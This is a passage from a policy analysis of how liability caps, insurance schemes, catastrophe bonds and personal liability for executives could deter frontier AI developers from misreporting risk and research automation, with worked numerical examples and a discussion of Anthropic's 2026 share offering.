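*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. It would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable, and victims could not sue anyone else for the same harm. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance up to the cap. The cap would keep premiums affordable, and making only one party liable would reduce lawsuits and let insurers concentrate their money on one policy. Insurers would also have to pool their resources, which would remove the competition that discourages prevention.

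If a developer filed a false report, the insurer would charge too little, and the pool might hold too little money. Near misses would also be easy to hide, because outsiders may never learn that a disaster almost happened. Even an honest developer might dispute whether an event is an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that parties may disagree about what that term includes.

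The ceiling is the most doubtful part. Trout argues that a company's assets limit its liability anyway, so a ceiling well above them, combined with insurance, is an improvement, which is true of C. But Trout also thinks that a ceiling far above $200 billion would produce little extra care, and $200 billion is well below what A and B own. A false report that gains A $20 billion could cost it up to $30 billion in expected damages without a ceiling, but only $2 billion with the ceiling. If the legal maximum fine stayed low, the ceiling could remove A's main reason to tell the truth.

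A ceiling also amounts to a public subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear the losses above it while shareholders keep the profits. Trout and colleagues reply that the government could charge for its promise, and that it has earned a modest surplus from Price–Anderson. But no disaster has come near the limit, which makes a surplus easy to earn. They concede that the comparable terrorism insurance programme is a plain subsidy, and that there is some evidence it has encouraged moral hazard.

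The sums are also small compared with the losses AI could cause. To match the second nuclear layer, the roughly five large developers would each have to contribute over $3 billion, and their combined contributions would cover only 0.3% of the $5 trillion catastrophe. All American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital in 2023, which could have covered less than a quarter of it.

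### Four ways to charge for the rest

Several proposals deal with harm that ordinary insurance does not cover. They differ in who pays and when, and in how much they depend on what developers report.

| Arrangement | Who pays | When | Information it relies on | Effect of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | Other developers, once the one at fault has nothing left | After a disaster | What developers know about each other | They do not see the risk they share |
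| Punitive damages for warning accidents | The developer that caused the smaller accident | After that accident | A court's estimate of the larger danger | The accident looks like an ordinary fault |
| State insurance with risk-based fees | Every developer above a size threshold | Before each training run | Expert forecasts and measures of computing power | The fee is too low |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | They deposit the money in advance and lose it after a disaster | Risk assessments given to investors | Investors accept too little interest |

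**Shared residual liability.** Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in 2025 that frontier developers should share any damages that one of them can't pay. Suppose C causes $1 trillion of harm. C pays the $5 billion it has, and A and B divide the remaining $995 billion in proportion to their assets. A would owe about $853 billion and B about $142 billion. C loses no more than before, so its own incentives hardly change. But A and B now have a large financial interest in whether C's reports are true, and they have engineers who could spot an implausible figure.

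To use that knowledge, the developers would need access to each other's secrets, which competitors are reluctant to give. A and B might also use safety as an excuse to keep C out of the market, or the three might agree to slow competition that benefits customers. A government could reduce these risks by letting an independent body do the inspections, as INPO does, and by limiting what its members may discuss.

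Firms that share losses also share an interest in secrecy. A and B pay only if a court finds C liable, so they would benefit from helping C defend itself after a disaster. Something like this happened after Three Mile Island. The plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging facts about both began to emerge. According to Trout's 2025 article, other nuclear companies pressed them to settle before the public learned more. Developers would have a reason to report a rival's false figures if doing so before a disaster excused them from part of their share of the losses.

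**Punitive damages.** The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts should award *punitive damages*, which are payments on top of the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could have become disasters too big to compensate. If an AI system caused $100 million of harm and could easily have caused far more, the developer would pay for the larger risk as well as the harm.

Suppose a flaw adds one percentage point to the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $50 billion. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first. For the developer to expect to pay $50 billion, the punitive damages for the smaller accident must be $500 billion. The judgment-proof problem then returns, because $500 billion is everything B has and a hundred times what C has. The proposal works better for smaller dangers. If the flaw added only a hundredth of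 a percentage point, the damages would be $5 billion, which C could barely pay.

A lawsuit can help uncover false reports, since a court can order a developer to hand over internal records. But Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate such dangers consistently, or that they could find many smaller accidents that reliably signal a larger one. Damages on this basis might also violate the constitutional right to due process. Developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their systems safer.

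Trout's alternative is state insurance, under which the government charges developers a fee before they train a large model. If experts think a training run adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe, the fee is $500 million, and a developer that can't pay it can't start the run. This avoids the judgment-proof problem because the government doesn't have to collect anything after a disaster. The nuclear programme also charged fees, but it based them on a plant's maximum output, so running a plant more safely didn't lower the fee.

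Trout would set the risk estimates by surveying experts, including the developers' own, and would pay them for honest answers using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts what the others will say, and an opinion scores well if it is more common than the experts predicted. If 30% of experts call a training run dangerous when the group had predicted about 15%, that answer scores log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. The other 70% answer "not dangerous", below the group's prediction of about 85%, so that answer scores about −0.19.

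Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger. Trout therefore suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. Developers could all agree to give low estimates, so the government would fine developers that collude and reward whistleblowers. Each developer would also be tempted to break such an agreement, because a high estimate raises only its rivals' fees.

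The method rewards experts for saying what they believe, which may be wrong. If B's false automation figures have misled most of them, they can all answer honestly and still set the fee too low. The false figures could also lower the fee because Trout would base it on *effective compute*, the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by a government estimate of how efficiently the developer's methods use them. AI systems that do research can make those methods more efficient. If the fee were proportional to effective compute, a developer that hid enough of this progress to halve the government's estimate would halve its fee.

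Trout would return much of the money to the industry as grants for safety research. Developers would choose projects by contributing to them, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the usual formula, a project receives a total of $16 million if four developers each give $1 million, but only $4 million if one developer gives the full $4 million. A developer could cheat by posing as four, so here too the government would have to check who is behind each payment.

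Insurers already use **catastrophe bonds** to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors, and Alphabet has used them for earthquake cover. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a trust for three years. They receive interest above the normal rate, and get their money back if no disaster defined in the bond occurs. If one does, the trust pays the money out. The developer's bankruptcy would not affect the payout.

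Catastrophe bonds could also put a public price on the danger. If the extra annual return investors demanded rose from 2% to 8% in a month, regulators would have good reason to ask what had changed. Trout and colleagues are sceptical, because investors know much less than the developers do and would still need someone to assess the risk. The cover is also expensive, because investors have to deposit the full amount. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance.

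A false report would harm investors more than victims, provided the bond pays whenever the disaster occurs, even if the developer's statements were false. Investors might then sue for fraud, but a bankrupt developer could not repay them. The payout should go to a fund for victims, because giving it to the developer would protect the company from the consequences of its own risk.

### Disasters that no payment can follow

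Some disasters would leave no courts to award damages and nobody to receive them. Trout accepts that the government could not pay for human extinction either. Only money collected beforehand could influence a developer's choices about such a risk, so the state insurance fee would really be a tax.

Insurance against smaller disasters could indirectly help prevent larger ones, since some of the same precautions might prevent both. Better control of AI agents, for example, could make both a power grid failure and a permanent loss of human control less likely. But a developer could also become very good at preventing the accidents its insurer pays for while neglecting a danger that has never led to a claim.

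The tax would be hard to set accurately. If the government valued eight billion lives at $10 million each, roughly the figure US agencies use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it would carry a tax of $80 billion, which B could pay and C could not. At one in a hundred million, the tax would be $800 million. No accident record could show which estimate was right. A false report that persuaded the experts to choose the lower one would save the developer about $79 billion on a single training run. If the chance of detection were 20%, the fine needed to deter that lie would be almost $400 billion, or about 80% of what B owns.

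## Making executives personally liable

Fines, bonds and insurance premiums cost a company money, but the executives who approve its reports can lose their careers or go to prison even if the company has nothing left to pay. The table shows five ways to put executives at risk and, assuming a 20% chance of detection, the largest personal gain that each would outweigh.

| Tool | Example | Largest personal gain it deters |
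|---|---|---|
| Signed certification | An officer vouches for the figures in a report | None alone, but it makes the other penalties easier to impose |
| Personal fine | $5 million | $1 million |
| Deferral or recovery of pay | $20 million of past bonuses | $4 million |
| Ban from office | Ten years, each costing $5 million in lost pay | $10 million |
| Prison | Several years | Depends on the person |

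A certification makes it harder for executives to claim that nobody told them what was in a report. If it raised the chance of proving knowledge from 50% to 80%, the overall detection probability in the earlier breakdown would rise from 15% to 24%, and developer B's required fine would fall from $133 billion to $83 billion.

*Deferral* means the company pays a bonus only after several years, and only if no violation has come to light. *Recovery*, or clawback, means the executive must return a bonus already received. Deferral is usually more reliable, because nobody has to sue an executive who has spent the money. Deferred pay works like a personal bond if an outside trustee holds the money and creditors can't take it when the company fails. A ban takes away future earnings, so it can hurt an executive with few savings, but it has little effect on one about to retire.

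### When punishing staff adds to punishing the company

In the simplest model, it makes no difference whether the state fines a company or the employee who broke the rule, because together they lose the same amount. A company that has to pay can cut the employee's bonus, and an employee who has to pay can demand a higher salary for taking the risk.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, ask whether the state should punish employees when the company is already liable. The answer depends largely on how severely a company can discipline its own staff. It can dismiss people and withhold their bonuses, but it can't imprison them, so someone who expects to gain more from breaking the law than the job is worth may still break it. The problem is harder with senior executives, because they would have to discipline themselves.

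Prison costs society more than a fine does, because the public pays for the prison and the prisoner can't work. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) still consider prison a possible second-best option when a person has too little money for a fine to deter them, or when the law caps fines too low. Both problems arise with AI developers, since C can't pay its required fine and California's SB 53 caps even A's fine at $1 million.

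Punishing only executives wouldn't work well either. Coffee (2022) argues that executives can be deterred, but that the most senior ones are hard to identify and prosecute. Holding the company liable too helps because it gives the company a reason to monitor its employees and turn in those responsible. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, consider how to divide liability between a company and its employees and how to structure the company's share. The structure matters because a company that investigates its staff may uncover evidence against itself. Lower fines for companies that report what they find can offset that risk, though Coffee would reserve leniency for concrete steps that improve deterrence. Handing over the messages in which a manager ordered staff to relabel computing jobs would be such a step.

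### What an owner and a salaried signer stand to lose

Suppose C's founder owns a share s of the company. A false report gains the founder s × g, and a fine that takes everything C has costs the founder s × W. The lie stops paying when

p × s × W ≥ s × g

The share s cancels out, leaving p ≥ g/W, the same condition as for the company. With a 20% stake, the founder gains $400 million from C's lie and risks losing $1 billion, for an average loss of $200 million. A personal fine doesn't change these amounts if all the founder's wealth is in C's shares, because the company's fine has already made those shares worthless.

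If the founder also has wealth V outside the company, a personal fine can deter the lie when

V ≥ s × (g/p − W)

V has to be at least $1 billion for the founder with 20% of C and $50 million for an executive with 1%, so personal fines are more useful against people with small stakes.

The relevant stake is financial, and people with a lot of control can have a much smaller stake in a false report than their votes suggest. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a share with no economic rights, though a separate trust would elect most of the board.

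Suppose that a salaried officer signs C's report and would earn an extra $1 million if it is false. With a 20% chance of detection, a $5 million fine is enough to deter the officer. Many executives at a leading developer could pay that, although a middle manager might not be able to. But if the officer would also lose a job worth $3 million by refusing to sign, the gain from signing is $4 million and the required fine is $20 million. Protecting officers who refuse to sign from dismissal would reduce the required fine again.

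C could also afford to pay the officer to take the risk, because lying gains it $2 billion and costs it $1 billion on average. A secret payment of $10 million would raise the fine needed to deter the officer by $50 million. But the payment would leave evidence, which the officer could trade for leniency.

It is harder to compensate an executive for a prison sentence than for a fine. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracks all 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible in 788 cases of false financial reporting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and 28% had faced criminal charges and penalties, with prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years. These figures cover only people the authorities had caught. If the same proportion of executives caught misreporting AI research automation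 faced criminal charges, a 20% chance of detection would mean about a 6% chance of being charged.

If the risk of prison is 6%, a sentence would deter the salaried officer with $1 million to gain if it felt as bad as losing about $17 million. Several years in prison and the end of a career would probably feel that bad to most people. To deter the founder with 20% of C, a sentence would have to feel as bad as losing another $3.3 billion, more than three times what the founder's stake could cover. Some founders would give up everything they own to stay out of prison, so the threat could deter them when no fine would, but others might accept a 6% risk.

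The case of B's founder shows how little fines can deter when legal caps are low. The founder owns 20% of B, and so gains $4 billion from B's lie but bears only $200,000 of a $1 million company fine. Until legislatures raise the caps, only the threat of prison or a ban could be much of a deterrent.

### Personal liability in existing law

American and British law already make executives personally liable, mostly for financial reporting. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' reports. The table compares it with four other sources of personal liability.

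| Rule | Who is liable | What the other side must show | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes–Oxley, section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief of a listed company | A false certification | Civil fines and bans |
| Sarbanes–Oxley, section 906 | The same officers | Knowledge that the report broke the rules | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if wilful |
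| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Anyone who lies to the federal government | A knowing, wilful and material falsehood | Usually up to $250,000 and 5 years in prison |
| Securities Act, section 11 | Directors, and officers who sign a share offering | A material misstatement; a reasonable investigation is a defence | Investors' losses |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Managers with the power to prevent a violation | Authority and a failure to use it | Depends on the law that the company broke |
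| UK Senior Managers Regime | Approved managers of financial firms | A failure to take reasonable steps | Unlimited fines and bans |

Section 302 is the best template for automation reports because it covers the process that produces the numbers as well as the numbers themselves. Officers certify that they have reviewed the report and know of no material falsehood in it. They also certify that they are responsible for internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about any serious weakness or any fraud by managers. An officer of an AI developer could likewise certify the system that sorts computing jobs into categories. Many companies also ask lower-level managers to sign for their own departments. If AI developers did the same, it would help an examiner find out who relabelled a job.

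Section 906 adds the threat of prison, but it applies only to reports that contain financial statements. Its $5 million maximum fine is just enough to deter the salaried officer with $1 million to gain.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements does not cover the confidential summaries of internal-use risks. The general law against false statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001, narrows this gap because it already covers reports to the Department of Commerce. An executive who knowingly lied in a summary could still go to prison. But prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt, and courts are reluctant to convict people for answers that are literally true. A developer that exploited the vague line between AI that "collaborates" and AI that "leads" would have a good defence.

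The *responsible corporate officer doctrine* lets prosecutors convict executives without proving that they knew about a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain whose Baltimore warehouse had rats. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. His fine was $250. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not proved that they knew about the contamination.

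It would be fairer to apply this doctrine to the duty to keep records than to the accuracy of automation figures, where it would punish honest errors. If a research director had the authority to preserve the compute logs but let staff delete them, the regulator could penalise the director without proving a plan to deceive.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, assigns each part of a firm to a named person before anything goes wrong. Regulators approve the person and keep a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can hold the manager liable by showing that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

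The closest British precedent for penalising an executive over a false report to a regulator is the case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2019 the bank sent the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) a letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA found that Staley had recklessly approved two misleading statements in the letter. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior financial posts and a fine of about £1.1 million. More than five years passed between the letter and the ruling, which is a good argument for deferring executives' pay for at least that long.

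### How securities law applied to Anthropic's threshold statement

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if it either observes or expects AI research assistance to double the pace of progress. The company based its statement on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the one to investors was about the direction of the research rather than a single model.

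The statement appeared in a *registration statement*, the document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Under section 11, investors can sue over any material falsehood or misleading omission in the version that takes effect. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November, according to the company's pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026), which comes to $93.5 billion.

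That total is also the most that investors could recover under section 11. If a company had sold the same number of shares at the same price, and exposure of a false statement about automation cut their value by 20%, claims could reach $18.7 billion, nearly 19,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The company would be liable even if it had been careful. Its directors, and the officers who signed the registration statement, would not be liable if they had investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement about automation. Otherwise, they could owe far more than they own, so they would be judgment-proof too.

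Section 11 compensates investors for losses, which limits its use against developers that understate automation. If investors learn that a developer is further ahead than it admitted, its shares might rise. Investors would have a claim if the truth also meant an expensive pause or new safeguards, and the shares fell as a result.

A forecast such as Anthropic's is also hard to challenge. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't fully assess the determination. Nothing in the public record suggests the determination was insincere. Reasonable people disagreed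 even about past models. METR thought the July models might have crossed the threshold, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic's successive drafts suggest how liability might encourage candour. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. In the 10 November version, it said that the threshold had been met and dropped a sentence saying that no current model had been designated as exceeding it. Since section 11 applies to the version that takes effect, a company can correct earlier drafts without penalty, much as ARI would protect good-faith corrections. But METR had published its reviews five days before the 10 November version, so the threat of lawsuits may not have been the reason for that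 change.

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, section 302 will require its chief executive and finance chief to certify its quarterly and annual reports, including any material statements about research automation. The confidential filings in ARI's blueprint would need a separate certification.

### What happened after the US required certifications

Prosecutors have brought few criminal cases for false certification. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge. In 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Bans on serving as an officer or director of a listed company are much more common. The SEC obtained them against 133 people in its 2023 financial year and 124 the year after. The bans cover many kinds of misconduct,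 so these figures don't measure how well certification works.

The effect of requiring executives to sign company reports is hard to isolate because Sarbanes–Oxley also changed auditing, internal controls and penalties. An SEC order from June 2002 allows a narrower test. It required the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports, most of them by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant market reaction, whether companies certified or failed to. Hirtle (2006) studied only the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their shares rose when they certified, especially at banks whose finances were harder for outsiders to judge. AI developers are also hard to judge from outside, so the bank result may be more relevant, but it comes from a small sample. Both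 studies measure what investors believed, not whether the reports became more accurate.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied companies' financial reports in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. Companies can make their profits look better through accounting choices, such as optimistic estimates of unpaid bills, or through changes to the business, such as cutting research to save money this quarter. The use of accounting choices rose from 1987 until 2002 and then fell significantly, while the use of business changes fell and then rose. The scandals themselves may have made companies more careful, so the study can't show that certification alone caused the shift.

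AI developers might make a similar switch. An officer afraid to certify a false figure could have a researcher click "approve" on each batch of an AI agent's experiments, so that the work counts as supervised and the report is literally true. ARI's test of meaningful oversight is meant to catch this, though it leaves room for dispute.

Signing a form probably does little unless a penalty backs it up. A 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form rather than the bottom. Kristal and colleagues (2020), who included the original authors, found no such effect in a direct replication with 1,235 people or in five related experiments with 4,559 people. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 because of evidence that some of its data were fabricated.

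### Officers in AI laws and bills

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Article 101 of the EU AI Act all fine the developer, and none makes an executive personally liable for a false automation figure.

The FRONTIER Act requires signatures from outsiders but not from the developer's executives. In the U.S. House text, the lead auditor must certify the results of each compliance audit. For the largest developers, the verifier's lead partner must also certify that each assessment is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer only has to name three contacts in its registration, although the auditor must assess whether the developer has given senior staff responsibility for its safety framework. The bill's prison sentence for defying an emergency order also covers people who direct others to defy one, but not people who file false reports.

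ARI would go slightly further by requiring each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. ARI's blueprint doesn't require that officer to sign the quarterly automation filings, but adding this requirement would be a small change because the filings are already modelled on SEC reports that executives must certify.

Two laws outside frontier AI show how legislators could do this. New York's financial regulator, which also houses the state's new AI oversight office, requires the firms it supervises to report each year on their cybersecurity. The most senior executive and the head of information security must either certify that the firm complied or sign a statement of where it fell short. The second option is useful because it gives an honest officer something true to sign when the firm hasn't complied. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023,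 the communications regulator can require a technology company to name a senior manager when it answers a request for information. A named manager who fails to take all reasonable steps to prevent a knowingly false answer can go to prison for up to two years.

### Who ends up paying a personal fine

A $5 million fine doesn't deter an officer whose company pays it. Delaware, where Anthropic and many other US companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse executives for fines and legal costs if they acted in good faith. It also lets the company buy them insurance for claims it isn't allowed to reimburse. This *directors' and officers' insurance* normally excludes deliberate fraud, but the exclusion often applies only after a final court judgment. Most cases settle before that, so the insurer usually pays.

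Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found only 13 cases over 25 years in which outside directors of listed US companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. In one of them, twelve former directors of WorldCom agreed in 2005 to pay $24.75 million to investors who had bought the company's bonds. The investors' representative had insisted that the directors pay personally, and an earlier version of the deal set the amount at about a fifth of their net worth, excluding their homes and pensions.

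Legislators can prohibit companies from paying executives' fines or insuring against them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids financial firms to do either for fines it imposes on their staff. A 2022 SEC rule requires listed companies to recover executives' bonus pay that was too high because of an accounting error, and forbids them to compensate the executives for the loss. An AI law could impose a similar ban for fines over knowingly false reports, while letting companies pay for an executive's defence until a court decides the case, since an innocent officer without help with legal costs might have to settle. A company could still get around the ban by raising the officer's salary in advance, which is a reason to use disqualification and prison as well as fines for the most serious lies.

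### Scapegoats, cautious reports and recruitment

Personal liability may fall on the wrong people. After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, US courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denies wrongdoing. He remained in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. An AI developer might appoint a junior compliance officer to sign its reports and take the blame.

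A law could require signatures from both the chief executive and the head of research. The chief executive has the power to change the report, and the head of research is likely to know if it is wrong. At least one signer should live where the regulator can enforce a judgment. The HealthSouth verdict shows that a signature doesn't guarantee a conviction, so the law should also make signing without reasonable enquiries a separate civil violation, with a much smaller fine than for filing a false report.

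Officers who fear fines may also write less useful reports. If an honest officer has a 5% chance of being mistakenly fined $5 million for each report, the expected fine is $250,000 per report, or $1 million a year for quarterly reports. The officer might respond by giving wide ranges and pages of caveats, or by overstating automation to be safe. Vagueness is more likely than overstatement, because a high figure could force the developer to pause its research. The regulator could discourage vagueness by requiring a single best estimate alongside the range, with the logs used to calculate it, and by protecting officers whose estimates were reasonable when they made them.

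Some executives may refuse the job or move to another country. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) studied more than 8,000 US companies around the time of Sarbanes–Oxley and found that insurance premiums for directors and officers had doubled. Directors' pay also rose, especially at small companies, and boards recruited fewer serving executives. But boards grew larger on average, so companies could still fill the seats. Paying the executive who signs the report an extra $1 million a year would be a minor expense in an industry where, according to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Meta offered some researchers signing bonuses of $100 million in 2025. A real risk of prison for an honest mistake would be a much stronger reason to leave, so criminal penalties should apply only to people who knew that the report was false.
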